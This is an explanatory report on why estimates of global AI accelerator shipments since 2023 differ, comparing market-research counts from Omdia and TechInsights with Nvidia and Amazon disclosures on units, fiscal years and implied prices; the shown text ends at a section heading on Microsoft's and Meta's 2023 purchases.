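# Estimates of Global AI Accelerator Shipments Since 2023: Why They Differ and How They Compare with Company Disclosures

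## What a count of AI chips measures

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a data-centre chip that companies build or sell mainly to train and run artificial intelligence models. This work requires very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations, and an accelerator performs many of them at once. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its accelerators GPUs (graphics processing units) because they descend from chips that draw images for video games. The supply of accelerators limits how many models laboratories can train and how many people can use them, so governments, investors and researchers want to know how large it is. Nobody publishes a full count, so market-research firms, bank analysts and research groups estimate it. Their figures for Nvidia in 2023 range from about half a million to 3.76 million.

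Several companies help make each chip. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD design accelerators and sell them to others. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, makes the silicon, and electronics firms such as Foxconn and Wistron mount it on boards for server makers. Google, Amazon and Meta design custom accelerators, which are AI chips for their own use. According to Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI chip sales, Google sets the overall design of its chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), while the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design, orders the TPUs from TSMC and sells them to Google. In China, Huawei and Cambricon also design accelerators.

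The biggest cloud and internet companies account for more than half of Nvidia's sales by value. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue for the quarter ending 25 October 2026. Of that, $60.1 billion came from these "hyperscale" customers and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

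Chip sellers usually disclose sums of money rather than unit counts. Epoch AI points out that Nvidia and AMD report even their unsold chips as a dollar balance. Sellers probably withhold unit counts because anyone who has both revenue and units can work out the average price, which would be useful to a customer negotiating a purchase. A company that designs a chip for its own use may have no sales of it to report.

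### Four figures for one year

In 2023 Nvidia's best AI chip was the H100, and demand for it far exceeded supply. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia to Sell 550,000 H100 GPUs for AI in 2023* reports that insiders told the Financial Times Nvidia would ship around 550,000 H100s that year. Nvidia declined to comment.

The market-research firm Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped 900 tons of H100s in the second quarter, which Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Reportedly Shipping 900 Tons of H100 AI GPUs This Quarter*, equated to 300,000 units. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter*, Omdia calculated the weight from the number of chips it believed Nvidia had shipped, so the weight is not an independent check on the count. For the third quarter, Omdia estimated nearly half a million H100s and A100s (the A100 is the H100's predecessor), in a commentary that appeared in Data Center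 Knowledge's *Server Market Will Be Worth Nearly $196bn in 2027*. In June 2024, Data Center Dynamics (2024) reported a study by TechInsights, a semiconductor research firm, that gave a full-year total of 3.76 million.

| Figure | Chips counted | Period | Estimate by | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 | H100s | Second quarter of 2023 | Omdia | Zuhair |
| Nearly 500,000 | H100s and A100s | Third quarter of 2023 | Omdia | Data Center Knowledge |
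| About 550,000 | H100s | All of 2023, as a forecast | Financial Times, from insiders | Tom's Hardware |
| 3.76 million | Data-centre GPUs | All of 2023 | TechInsights | Data Center Dynamics |

No two rows cover the same chips over the same period. Omdia's figures for two quarters add up to about 800,000 chips, well above the Financial Times figure for the whole year, although some of the chips Omdia counts are A100s.

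### Dies, packages, servers and racks

A die is one piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A package is the finished chip module, which combines one or more compute dies with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the dies and supplies them with data. TSMC joins the dies and memory with a process called CoWoS. A server is a computer that holds several packages, often eight for the H100, and a rack is a cabinet of servers.

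Each H100 package has one compute die, so counting compute dies gives the same number as counting packages. Blackwell, the generation that followed in late 2024, and Rubin both have two large compute dies in each package, so counting dies gives twice the number. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

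The single-rack version of the GB200 NVL72, a Blackwell system, can be counted as 1 rack, 18 compute nodes, 36 superchips, 72 GPU packages or 144 dies. As Nvidia describes it, each node has two GB200 "superchips". Nvidia's product page defines a superchip as two Blackwell GPUs and one ordinary processor, and each GPU is a package containing two dies. In its marketing, Nvidia also describes all 72 GPUs as acting like a single giant GPU, which would allow a count of one.

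Nvidia has used both units. In March 2025 it announced the upcoming Rubin rack as the "NVL144", after the number of dies, and in January 2026 it went back to "NVL72", after the number of packages, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026). Lockwood notes that the rack had 72 packages under either name. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke in late 2025 of 6 million Blackwell GPUs, he was also counting dies, which meant 3 million packages. From here on, "chip" means a package, which is the more useful unit because it is closest to what Nvidia prices and a buyer installs.

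Servers contain much besides accelerators, so anyone converting server spending into a number of chips must first subtract the cost of the other parts. Epoch AI cites an estimate that a complete eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38 per cent more than the eight GPUs alone. Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete servers, and companies such as Dell and Supermicro build most of the other servers that use them.

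### H100s, Hopper chips and data-centre GPUs

The terms "H100", "Hopper" and "data-centre GPUs" each cover more chips than the one before, though news reports often use them interchangeably. The H100 is a single model. Hopper is the generation it belongs to, which also includes the H200, with more memory, and two versions that Nvidia made for China under American export rules, the H800 and the much weaker H20. Data-centre GPUs are all the GPUs Nvidia sells for data centres, including all of Hopper, the older A100 and its Chinese version, the A800, and lower-grade chips such as the L40.

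Analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s, its Hopper model for China, in 2024, according to a Reuters report cited by Epoch AI. Including China therefore raises a count of Hopper chips for that year by about a million. Huang's late-2025 total of 4 million Hopper chips excluded China. In 2023, the A800 and H800, also made for China, together brought in around a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until the United States banned their export there in October.

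Sales of lower-grade chips are the hardest to estimate. Epoch AI found so little information on the L40 that it set sales to zero in its model, although one analyst had forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023. TrendForce, another market-research firm, noted that a sister chip, the L40S, began to add to Nvidia's revenue in autumn 2023. Cheaper chips affect a unit total more than a revenue total, because each dollar buys more of them, so two analysts can agree on Nvidia's revenue and still publish very different counts.

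### From the order to a working chip

Months pass between the order for a chip and its first use. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) trace the steps through a hypothetical example, which they say exaggerates the delays. Nvidia places an order in March. TSMC spends several months turning blank wafers into chips, then packages and tests them. Foxconn mounts the chips on modules, and Wistron fits eight modules to a baseboard with the switches that connect them. Nvidia ships the boards and books the revenue in July. The server maker Supermicro builds the machines, helps to install them and books its revenue as late as October. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, can offer the servers to customers from November.

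Chips that have been ordered may not exist yet. Amazon raised its order for Nvidia chips to 3 million in August 2026, but deliveries run through 2028 and include models from later generations, according to TweakTown's *Amazon triples its NVIDIA AI GPU order to 3 million chips* (2026). Some orders may never be delivered. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026 (IFP, 2026), when the US government was allowing such exports only case by case.

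A produced chip has left the factory but may still be in the seller's inventory. A shipped chip has left the seller, and a deployed chip is running in a data centre. The installed stock is all the chips delivered so far, minus those that have failed or been retired. Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready to install, whether or not they are running. It does not subtract retirements, reasoning that old chips are a small part of the total because sales have grown so fast. Its cumulative count is therefore slightly above the true installed stock, and further above the number of chips running on any given day.

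Press reports mix these stages. Tom's Hardware described the 550,000 H100s of 2023 as chips that Nvidia would ship. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H100 GPU sells like hot cakes with high profit margins* (2023) described them as chips that TSMC would deliver to Nvidia. Asia Business Daily's *Will Nvidia Rise Further Next Year... Quadrupling Shipments of $40,000 AI Chips* describes them as "contracted" in one line and as produced in another. A chip that TSMC delivers in December can reach a customer the following year, so these descriptions do not all give the same total for 2023.

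### Calendar years and fiscal years

Nvidia's financial year ends in late January and is named after the year it ends in. Fiscal 2024 ran from February 2023 to January 2024, so it nearly matches calendar 2023. Journalists often don't distinguish fiscal years from calendar years. Data Center Dynamics gave Nvidia's revenue "in 2023" as $60.9 billion, which is the fiscal 2024 figure in Nvidia (2024). TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) uses "Q3 2026" for a quarter in fiscal 2027.

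Nvidia's fiscal 2024 includes January 2024 but not January 2023, and this one-month shift from calendar 2023 matters because sales were growing very fast. Data-centre revenue was $18.4 billion in the quarter to January 2024, up 409 per cent from about $3.6 billion a year earlier. If sales were even within each quarter, revenue was about $6.1 billion in January 2024 and $1.2 billion in January 2023. Fiscal 2024 revenue would therefore be about $5 billion higher than calendar 2023 revenue, a difference of roughly a tenth of the fiscal-year total of $47.5 billion. Mistaking fiscal 2024 for calendar 2024 produces a much larger error, since data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion in fiscal 2025, which covers most of calendar 2024.

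Nvidia's fiscal quarters also differ from calendar quarters. Omdia's figure of half a million chips for "3Q23" accompanied data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion, which TrendForce assigns to Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, August to October. Quarters also vary in length. Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion for the quarter that began in late October 2026, 12 per cent more than in the previous quarter, but the new quarter has an extra week. Over the usual 13 weeks, the same pace would yield about $121 billion, a rise of 4 per cent. Epoch AI converts fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming a constant rate of sales within each period, and accepts a small error when sales are rising or falling.

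### Who publishes the figures, and why

Market-research firms such as Omdia, TechInsights and TrendForce sell data to companies that make, buy or invest in hardware. These customers want to know the size of a market and each supplier's share, so the firms design their counts to measure both. Omdia's GPU figure was part of a forecast for all types of server. TechInsights counted 3.85 million chips from Nvidia, AMD and Intel for 2023, 98 per cent of them Nvidia's. Including every product in the category, whatever its performance, makes sense for calculating market share, but it makes the total a poor guide to how many H100s there were.

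Bank analysts estimate units to forecast profits and value shares. They multiply units by the average selling price to get revenue. Huang's late-2025 figures for Hopper, $100 billion of revenue from 4 million chips, imply an average selling price of $25,000. Costs matter to these analysts as much as prices, and the investment bank Raymond James estimated that an H100 cost Nvidia about $3,320 to make. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the example of the March order, also writes partly for investors, and its 2023 model used units to calculate revenue, earnings and cash flow. Investors check the revenue figure, which can be right even if an analyst overstates the units and understates the price.

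Research groups have no such check. Epoch AI says it aims to understand AI progress and its effects on society, not to analyse the industry's finances. It is interested in total computing power, so it counts both chips and H100-equivalents, which express each chip's peak computing rate as a multiple of one H100's. *Data on AI Chip Sales* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI released it in January 2026. For most of its estimates, the top of the range is about twice the bottom. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American policy group, uses chip counts to judge export controls. It compared the computing power of the two million H200s that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered to that of one laboratory the size of OpenAI.

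Chip companies have the sales records, but a company that wants to show strong demand can choose which products to count, over what period and in which unit. CRN Asia reported that in the months before January 2026, Huang and other Nvidia officials responded to fears of an AI bubble by forecasting $500 billion in Blackwell and Rubin sales over two years. Huang's totals from late 2025 excluded China and counted Blackwell in dies.

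## What chip companies have disclosed

The few unit counts that chip companies have published are the best check on outside estimates. An estimate that contradicts a published count is probably wrong, provided both refer to the same chips at the same stage. Cambricon, unusually, reports units produced and sold in its annual report, but only for all its products together. Most of the other counts come from talks by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, and from Amazon's results announcements. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, according to Epoch AI.

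### Orders from four cloud companies, March 2025

At its developer conference in San Jose on 18 March 2025, Nvidia showed a slide that put purchases by the "Top 4 US CSPs" (cloud service providers) at "1.3M Hopper GPUs" for 2024 and "3.6M Blackwell GPUs So Far" for 2025. A note under the Blackwell figure read "2-GPUs per Chip". *NVIDIA's CEO Talks Up AI Factories* (Jander, 2025) names the four as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle.

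The note means that Nvidia was counting dies, so the 3.6 million Blackwell "GPUs" are 1.8 million packages. The Hopper figure needs no conversion. On the slide, Blackwell seems to have beaten Hopper by almost three to one, but in packages the increase is 38 per cent. (Neither ratio gives the growth in computing power, because a Blackwell package is much faster than a Hopper one.)

The slide did not specify whether the cloud companies had ordered these chips or received them. The next day, Huang told financial analysts that the 3.6 million were orders. He added that the number "under-represented the demand" because it left out Meta, smaller cloud providers and startups, as Cherney, Bajwa and Kachwala (2025) reported in *Nvidia CEO says orders for 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs exclude Meta*. Meta is one of the largest buyers of AI chips, but it uses them mostly for its own services, which is presumably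 why Nvidia left it off a list of cloud providers. It remains unclear whether the 1.3 million Hopper chips were orders or deliveries, though by March 2025 most chips ordered for 2024 had probably arrived.

Nvidia could not have delivered 1.8 million Blackwell packages by early 2025. Its Blackwell revenue was $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, the first in which it sold the chip in large numbers. Epoch AI assumes a price of $33,000 to $42,000 per package, which implies sales of about 260,000 to 330,000 packages that quarter.

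Press reports still described the orders as sales. The American Bazaar (2025) wrote that Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs in its 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January, and listed Meta instead of Oracle among the four buyers. Reading that figure as a count of packages would overstate deliveries more than tenfold. Zuhair (2025), in *NVIDIA Has Sold Over Three Million Blackwell AI GPUs This Year*, also wrote that Nvidia had shipped 3.6 million "units" and concluded that sales had almost tripled since Hopper. Jander converted the dies to packages correctly, but wrote that the cloud companies had already "bought" them.

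The Hopper figure is more useful for testing estimates because it sets a minimum. A credible estimate of Hopper sales in 2024 must be well above 1.3 million, since sales to Meta, CoreWeave and every other buyer have to be added to that number. The Blackwell figure shows how many chips four customers wanted by March 2025, and some of those chips arrived many months later.

### Counting dies

In *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) described counting dies instead of packages as the third rule of "Jensen math", their name for the way Huang arrives at headline figures. Under the first rule, Nvidia quotes a chip's computing rate as if the chip could skip half the numbers in a calculation, a shortcut that they say no one uses. This raises the H100's rate from 989 trillion to 1,979 trillion operations per second. Under the second, Nvidia adds the data a link can send to the data it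 can receive, so 900 gigabytes per second in each direction become 1.8 terabytes per second. Each of the three rules doubles the quoted figure without any change to the hardware.

Patel and colleagues expected the third rule to apply from Rubin onwards, beginning with the NVL144. The NVL576, a larger rack that Nvidia planned for 2027, would hold 144 packages with four dies in each. They joked that AMD should do the same and present a server with eight MI300X packages as a 64-GPU system, since each package contains eight small compute dies. Companies make dies of different sizes, so die counts mean little in comparisons between Nvidia's chips and those of other companies.

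Nvidia did not follow the rule consistently even in 2025. The same March slides list a Blackwell rack as having "72 Blackwell GPUs", which is the number of packages. On another slide, Nvidia described a 100-megawatt data centre with 600 Blackwell racks and 85,000 "GPU Dies", or about 142 per rack, which matches the 144 dies in a rack, allowing for rounding. In an October 2025 talk, Huang used both units, describing the Blackwell rack as 72 GPUs and later holding up part of a Rubin system with "four Rubin packages, or eight Rubin GPUs".

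In 2026 Nvidia seems to have returned to counting GPUs by package. It renamed the Rubin rack in January, and in March Huang previewed the 2027 rack as a system of 144 GPUs, according to Jon Peddie Research (2026), which matches the number of packages in the old NVL576. On 17 November Nvidia announced that the "Vera Rubin NVL72" had shipped. Nvidia could still use a different unit for its sales totals than for its rack names. If it reports a Rubin total in packages, Rubin sales will look half as large as they are beside the Blackwell totals, which Huang gave in dies.

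### Totals for Hopper and Blackwell, October 2025

Huang gave broader figures at a second Nvidia conference, in Washington on 28 October 2025. In the transcript published as *NVIDIA at GTC October* (2025), he says that Nvidia has "already shipped 6,000,000 of the Blackwells" and that Hopper came to 4 million GPUs "in its entire life". He explains that each Blackwell package contains two GPUs, so the 6 million GPUs amount to 3 million packages.

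Although these totals leave some questions open, they are much better for checking estimates than the March figures, because they include all types of customer and the Blackwell figure is explicitly for chips shipped.

One concerns geography. Huang first said that the numbers did not include China and Asia, then called them "just the West", and finally said that he was excluding China. Epoch AI interprets this as excluding only China. If he meant all of Asia, the numbers also leave out chips sold in countries such as Japan and Singapore. Adding only China's H20s from 2024 would bring Hopper's worldwide total to about 5 million, without counting the H800s of 2023 or the H20s of 2025.

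The periods these figures cover are also unclear. Nvidia was still selling Hopper chips in late 2025, so the generation's "entire life" was not over. Epoch AI treats the 4 million as sales up to October, but Huang may have included chips that Nvidia expected to sell by the end of the year. For Blackwell, he first gave the period as "several quarters", then as four quarters, then as three and a half. The summary printed above the transcript wrongly presents the 6 million as the number Nvidia expected to ship in five quarters.

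The October total is consistent with the March orders. If Nvidia had filled all of those orders by the end of October, the four cloud companies would have received 1.8 million of the 3 million packages, or 60 per cent. That share is plausible because the largest cloud and internet companies make up more than half of Nvidia's sales by value. This is only a modest check, as both numbers came from Huang.

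### The $500 billion forecast

In the same talk, Huang forecast 20 million GPUs and half a trillion dollars for Blackwell and the first Rubin chips through the end of 2026. He called this five times Hopper. The forecast revenue was five times the $100 billion Hopper had brought in, but the number of chips was five times Hopper's only when counted in dies. Counted in packages, the forecast was 10 million chips, two and a half times Hopper's 4 million.

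Prices support the interpretation that the 20 million figure counts dies, with two in each package. If it counted packages, $500 billion would average $25,000 per package, the same as the average Hopper chip and a very low price for a newer and larger product. If it counts dies, the average is $50,000 per package, close to the estimates Epoch AI cites of $44,000 to $49,000 per package for a complete Blackwell rack, including networking.

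Huang said the $500 billion would come in the next five quarters. Nvidia's finance staff corrected this, according to *NVIDIA's CEO “Misspoke” About $500 Billion Revenue From Blackwell + Rubin* (Zuhair, 2025). The sum was for everything shipped in 2025 and 2026, including chips already shipped, and it covered networking equipment as well as GPUs. Dividing the whole sum by the price of a GPU therefore overestimates the number of GPUs.

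Zuhair's account of the correction also has problems. Zuhair writes that 30 per cent of the total had shipped and $307 billion was still to come, but 30 per cent of $500 billion is $150 billion, which would leave $350 billion. The 30 per cent may have been a share of chips, since 6 million is 30 per cent of 20 million. Zuhair also puts Blackwell's revenue so far at $100 billion, which is Epoch AI's figure for Hopper.

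At a conference in March 2026, Huang described the figure in a third way. In Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), he recalls it as $500 billion of "very high confidence demand and purchase orders" through 2026 and raises it to at least $1 trillion through 2027. Demand can include chips not yet ordered, and orders can include chips not yet shipped. Converting the new forecast from dollars into chips requires assuming an average price for products that Nvidia had not yet sold.

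In November 2025, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, told analysts that the AI infrastructure projects the company had announced in the previous quarter added up to five million GPUs, as GamesBeat reported in *Nvidia has visibility into $500B in AI chip revenue through 2026*. This figure should not be included in a count of shipments because it refers to planned projects, which can take years to complete. Some of the chips may also be in Nvidia's $500 billion forecast.

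### Amazon's "landed" chips

Amazon (2026) gave a count for its Trainium2 chip on 5 February, saying in its results for the last quarter of 2025 that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". On that day's call with analysts, chief executive Andy Jassy said "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. The figure is therefore a minimum. Epoch AI argues that the true number is not much higher, because Amazon would have announced 1.5 million if it had reached that many.

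"Landed" has no standard meaning. Amazon may have meant chips that had arrived at its data centres, or only those that were running. Epoch AI thinks Amazon more likely meant running chips, because it wrote in the same line that the chips were "fully subscribed", meaning customers had taken all the available capacity.

The date of Amazon's Trainium2 figure is also uncertain. The accounts in the announcement run to 31 December, but the figure appears in a list of highlights since the previous results. Epoch AI concludes that it was probably the total as of 5 February.

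If Amazon counted only running chips, it had received more than 1.4 million by the end of 2025, but if it included chips that arrived in January, the year-end number was lower. Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million as its best estimate and suggests a margin of about 10 per cent.

That margin looks reasonable. In Epoch AI's rough timeline, about 650,000 Trainium2 chips arrive in the second half of 2025, or some 110,000 a month, so shifting the date by a month changes the total by about 8 per cent. Chips could well take a month to go from delivery to use. The biggest cloud companies took about a month to bring Nvidia's Rubin systems into production, and about two months for Blackwell (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*).

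In the same February announcement, Amazon said that Project Rainier, a cluster Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, has "500,000+" Trainium2 chips. The previous autumn, Jassy had said that the project would grow from 500,000 chips to 1 million by the end of the year, according to CRN's *Amazon CEO Explains Layoffs, Buying ‘A Lot Of Nvidia,’ AI Chip Innovation* (2025). The February figure neither confirms nor contradicts that forecast, so 1 million is not a disclosed count.

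On 29 April 2026 Amazon published a newer count with a different scope, saying it had landed more than 2.1 million AI chips over the previous 12 months, more than half of them Trainium. That makes at least 1.05 million Trainium chips and perhaps a million others, presumably mostly Nvidia's. Amazon did not break down the Trainium chips by generation, although it had started shipping Trainium3 at the beginning of the year.

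The April figure covers 12 months and the February one is a running total, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The two are consistent, though. Epoch AI's timeline shows about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips arriving in 2025, close to the April minimum for a slightly later period. Constellation Research's *AWS growth accelerates to 28% in Q1* describes the 2.1 million chips as "deployed", although Amazon had again written "landed".

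Amazon's revenue figures for its chips are harder to use. In February, it reported sales at an annual rate of more than $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton, its ordinary server processor. In April, it reported a rate of more than $20 billion, but that figure also included Nitro, a family of chips that handle networking and storage inside Amazon's servers. The increase therefore doesn't show that sales of the same chips doubled. Neither figure isolates Trainium, so they don't give a number of AI chips.

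Amazon also stated some commitments in gigawatts. In its April announcement, it said OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, with deliveries beginning in 2027, and Anthropic would secure up to five gigawatts of current and future generations. Converting these figures into chip counts requires knowing how much power each chip uses, including its share of cooling and networking, and this varies by generation. In his October 2025 talk, Huang calculated that one gigawatt would power 8,000 to 9,000 Rubin racks, or roughly 580,000 to 650,000 packages. His result does not apply to Trainium, which is smaller and uses less power.

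### Meta's "hundreds of thousands"

In March 2026 Meta put the number of its MTIA chips at "hundreds of thousands". Read literally, the phrase covers anything from 200,000 to just under a million. It would rule out an estimate of 50,000 or 3 million, but two estimates that differ by a factor of four could both be consistent with it.

### How precise the disclosures are

The table lists the counts that are specific enough to test an estimate. The ranges assume ordinary rounding, except for Amazon's figures, which are minimums.

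| Date | Chips counted | Stated figure | In packages | Stage | Who or what is left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 1.3 million | 1.25–1.35 million | Unclear | All but four cloud companies |
| March 2025 | Nvidia Blackwell, so far | 3.6 million dies | 1.78–1.83 million | Ordered | All but four cloud companies |
| October 2025 | Nvidia Hopper, whole generation | 4 million | 3.5–4.5 million | Sold | China, possibly all of Asia |
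| October 2025 | Nvidia Blackwell, so far | 6 million dies | 2.75–3.25 million | Shipped | China, possibly all of Asia |
| February 2026 | Amazon Trainium2, so far | Over 1.4 million | 1.4–1.5 million | "Landed" | Other Trainium generations |
| April 2026 | All Amazon's AI chips, previous 12 months | Over 2.1 million | At least 2.1 million | "Landed" | Earlier deliveries |

Rounding matters most for Hopper, where it makes the $25,000 average price that people often derive from Huang's numbers less exact than it looks. Any total between 3.5 million and 4.5 million would round to 4 million. If revenue was exactly $100 billion, the average price could be anywhere from about $22,000 to $29,000. The revenue is probably rounded too, which widens the range.

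American securities law forbids listed companies to mislead investors on stage as well as in filings, but companies prepare the two differently. Lawyers and accountants normally check a results announcement before publication. Huang was speaking to customers and partners, corrected himself on the number of quarters, and described the $500 billion in a way that Nvidia's finance staff had to amend. Nvidia prepares its financial reports most carefully, and the figures in them are in dollars.

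Amazon's counts have the advantage of appearing in writing in a results announcement, but they are not part of the accounts. The 1.4 million chips appear in a February list of highlights, alongside the audience for Thursday Night Football and the number of lost dogs that Ring doorbell cameras had helped to find. Amazon chooses what to list and can change how it defines a figure from one quarter to the next, as it did with its chip revenue.

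Companies can make a total look larger through their choice of unit, as Nvidia did by counting dies. They are much less likely to invent a figure, because investors can compare it with revenue and a false one could lead to lawsuits. The disclosures add up to fewer chips than exist worldwide, because every total in the table leaves out some customers, countries or chip generations.

Nvidia may also disclose less in future. Huang, who announced the October totals, resigned in November 2026. Kerravala reports that on the first earnings call after he left, with Kress as interim chief executive, management raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 from 70 to roughly 75 per cent. To convert that into a number of chips, an analyst must assume prices and a product mix for a year that has not yet begun.

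## Unit counts from market-research firms

Nvidia has not published a unit count for 2023, the year on which outside estimates disagree most. Huang's total of 4 million Hopper chips covers the whole generation, so it does not show how many chips Nvidia sold in any one year. Readers can still test an estimate for 2023 by dividing Nvidia's revenue by the estimated unit count to get an implied average price. If that price is far below what buyers paid for an A100 or an H100, the count must include cheaper products.

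Nvidia splits its data-centre revenue into networking equipment and "compute", which is mostly GPUs and the servers that hold them. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales database lists compute revenue of $11.3 billion for fiscal 2023 and $38.9 billion for fiscal 2024. These fiscal years nearly match calendar 2022 and 2023. Epoch AI estimates that an A100 sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in those years, and an H100 for $27,000 to $35,000 in 2023.

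### Omdia's quarterly counts for 2023

Omdia estimated that Nvidia shipped over 300,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2023 and expected similar sales in the following quarters. Tom's Hardware calculated that this pace would amount to 1.2 million H100s a year, more than twice the Financial Times figure of 550,000.

Omdia's count is probably somewhat high, because it is close to the most that Nvidia's revenue allows. Data-centre revenue was $10.3 billion in the nearest fiscal quarter, May to July. About 82 per cent of it that year came from compute, which gives roughly $8.4 billion for the quarter. At $27,000 each, the bottom of Epoch AI's price range, 300,000 H100s would have brought in $8.1 billion. That leaves very little for the A100 and its Chinese version, which Nvidia was still selling. Tom's Hardware supposed that Omdia had included the H800, but that would barely change the revenue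 estimate, because the H800 cost about as much as the H100.

For the third quarter, Omdia's figure of nearly half a million H100s and A100s fits the revenue better. Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $14.5 billion would have included about $11.9 billion of compute, or $24,000 per chip, between the prices of the two models. This agreement is weak evidence, though, because Omdia had already used the revenue to confirm the count. Its analysts wrote in Data Center Knowledge that the $14.5 billion matched their expectations, and inferred that Nvidia had shipped as many chips as they expected. But the revenue could also have matched if they had overestimated the units and underestimated the price.

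Omdia predicted more than half a million chips for the fourth quarter, which brings its total to about 1.3 million over nine months, excluding the first quarter and any A100s from the second. Omdia put Nvidia's full-year revenue from data-centre GPUs at $34 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is the 'kingmaker,' says analyst firm Omdia*. At an average of $25,000 per chip, that would be about 1.4 million chips, so Omdia's unit and revenue estimates are roughly consistent.

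DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publisher with its own research arm, instead forecast server shipments, which it put at around 172,000 high-end AI servers in 2023, five times as many as the year before. If each held eight accelerators, that would be about 1.4 million accelerators, although some of these servers probably contained chips from Nvidia's competitors.

By comparison, the Financial Times figure looks too low. Even at $35,000 each, 550,000 H100s would have brought in $19.3 billion, half of Nvidia's compute revenue for the year. The other half would have had to come from A100s and the chips for China. Yet China accounted for only about a fifth of sales when Nvidia could still export there, and A100 revenue was falling by September.

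### TechInsights' 3.76 million

TechInsights counted 3.76 million Nvidia data-centre GPUs shipped in 2023, far more than Omdia's quarterly figures suggest. That was up 42 per cent from 2.64 million in 2022. Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA's GPU shipment volume last year was exposed* (2024), the fullest account of the study, also reports TechInsights' estimate that Nvidia's revenue from these GPUs rose from $10.9 billion in 2022 to $36.2 billion in 2023. Both revenue estimates are close to Nvidia's own compute revenue, so the difference from Omdia is in the unit counts.

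| Year | Nvidia GPUs, by TechInsights' count | Nvidia's compute revenue | Implied average price | Implied price using TechInsights' revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.64 million | $11.3 billion | $4,300 | $4,100 |
| 2023 | 3.76 million | $38.9 billion | $10,300 | $9,600 |

An average of $10,300 is about the price of the cheapest A100s, in a year when the H100 cost roughly three times as much and brought in most of the revenue. The 2022 average is even harder to explain with flagship chips alone. Nvidia's main AI chip that year was the A100, and all of its compute revenue would have bought only 1.13 million A100s at $10,000 each, so at least 1.5 million of the 2.64 million GPUs must have been cheaper cards.

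Neither Wallstreetcn nor Data Center Dynamics lists the models that TechInsights counted. Before the L40, Nvidia's lower-grade data-centre cards included the A30 and the A40, which suit lighter work such as graphics and running small models. CoreWeave's fleet shows how common such cards were. At the end of 2022, CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs and 10 megawatts of capacity, or 588 watts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the power for the rest of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its estimates of who owns AI chips takes this low figure as a sign that CoreWeave had A40s and other small cards as well as A100s. A year later, after CoreWeave had bought many H100s, the average was 1,321 watts.

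The change between the two years gives a rough idea of how many of the 3.76 million units were H100s. Units rose by 1.12 million and compute revenue by $27.6 billion, or about $24,600 per extra unit, which is not far below the price of an H100. The simplest explanation is that Nvidia sold about a million H100s while its sales of cheaper cards stayed fairly steady. This figure is approximate because sales of A100s and small cards also changed. But it is close to the estimates from Omdia, which counted only the expensive models, and Epoch AI, which puts Nvidia's 2023 sales at over 1 million.

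News sites published conflicting versions of TechInsights' figures for AMD and Intel. TechInsights' total for Nvidia, AMD and Intel was 3.85 million, which leaves 90,000 for AMD and Intel together. Wallstreetcn gives AMD 500,000 and Intel 400,000. Both numbers probably have an extra zero, since 50,000 and 40,000 add up to 90,000. TweakTown gives the two companies 710,000, which also cannot be right if the total is 3.85 million.

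### A market of $17.7 billion

TechInsights' *Data-Center AI Chip Market*, published earlier in 2024, put the whole market for data-centre AI chips in 2023 at $17.7 billion, with 65 per cent for Nvidia, 22 per cent for Intel and 11 per cent for AMD. Nvidia's share comes to $11.5 billion, less than a third of the $36.2 billion in the later study for the same year. The report's public summary does not define an AI chip.

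TechInsights may have mistaken Nvidia's fiscal 2023, which covers most of calendar 2022, for calendar 2023. Nvidia's compute revenue in that fiscal year was $11.3 billion, almost the same as its share here. But the summary mentions that Nvidia tripled its revenue in 2023, which makes this mistake less likely.

Intel's share would be worth $3.9 billion, yet Intel missed a 2024 sales target of just $500 million for Gaudi, its AI accelerator, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights presumably included some of the ordinary Intel processors that customers used to run AI models, which would make its definition broader than usual for Intel. But its figure for Nvidia is much too low under any definition that includes all of Nvidia's H100s, because Nvidia earned about $11.9 billion from compute in the third fiscal quarter alone. Without a definition, the $17.7 billion figure can't be used to estimate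 units.

### Microsoft's and Meta's purchases in 2023

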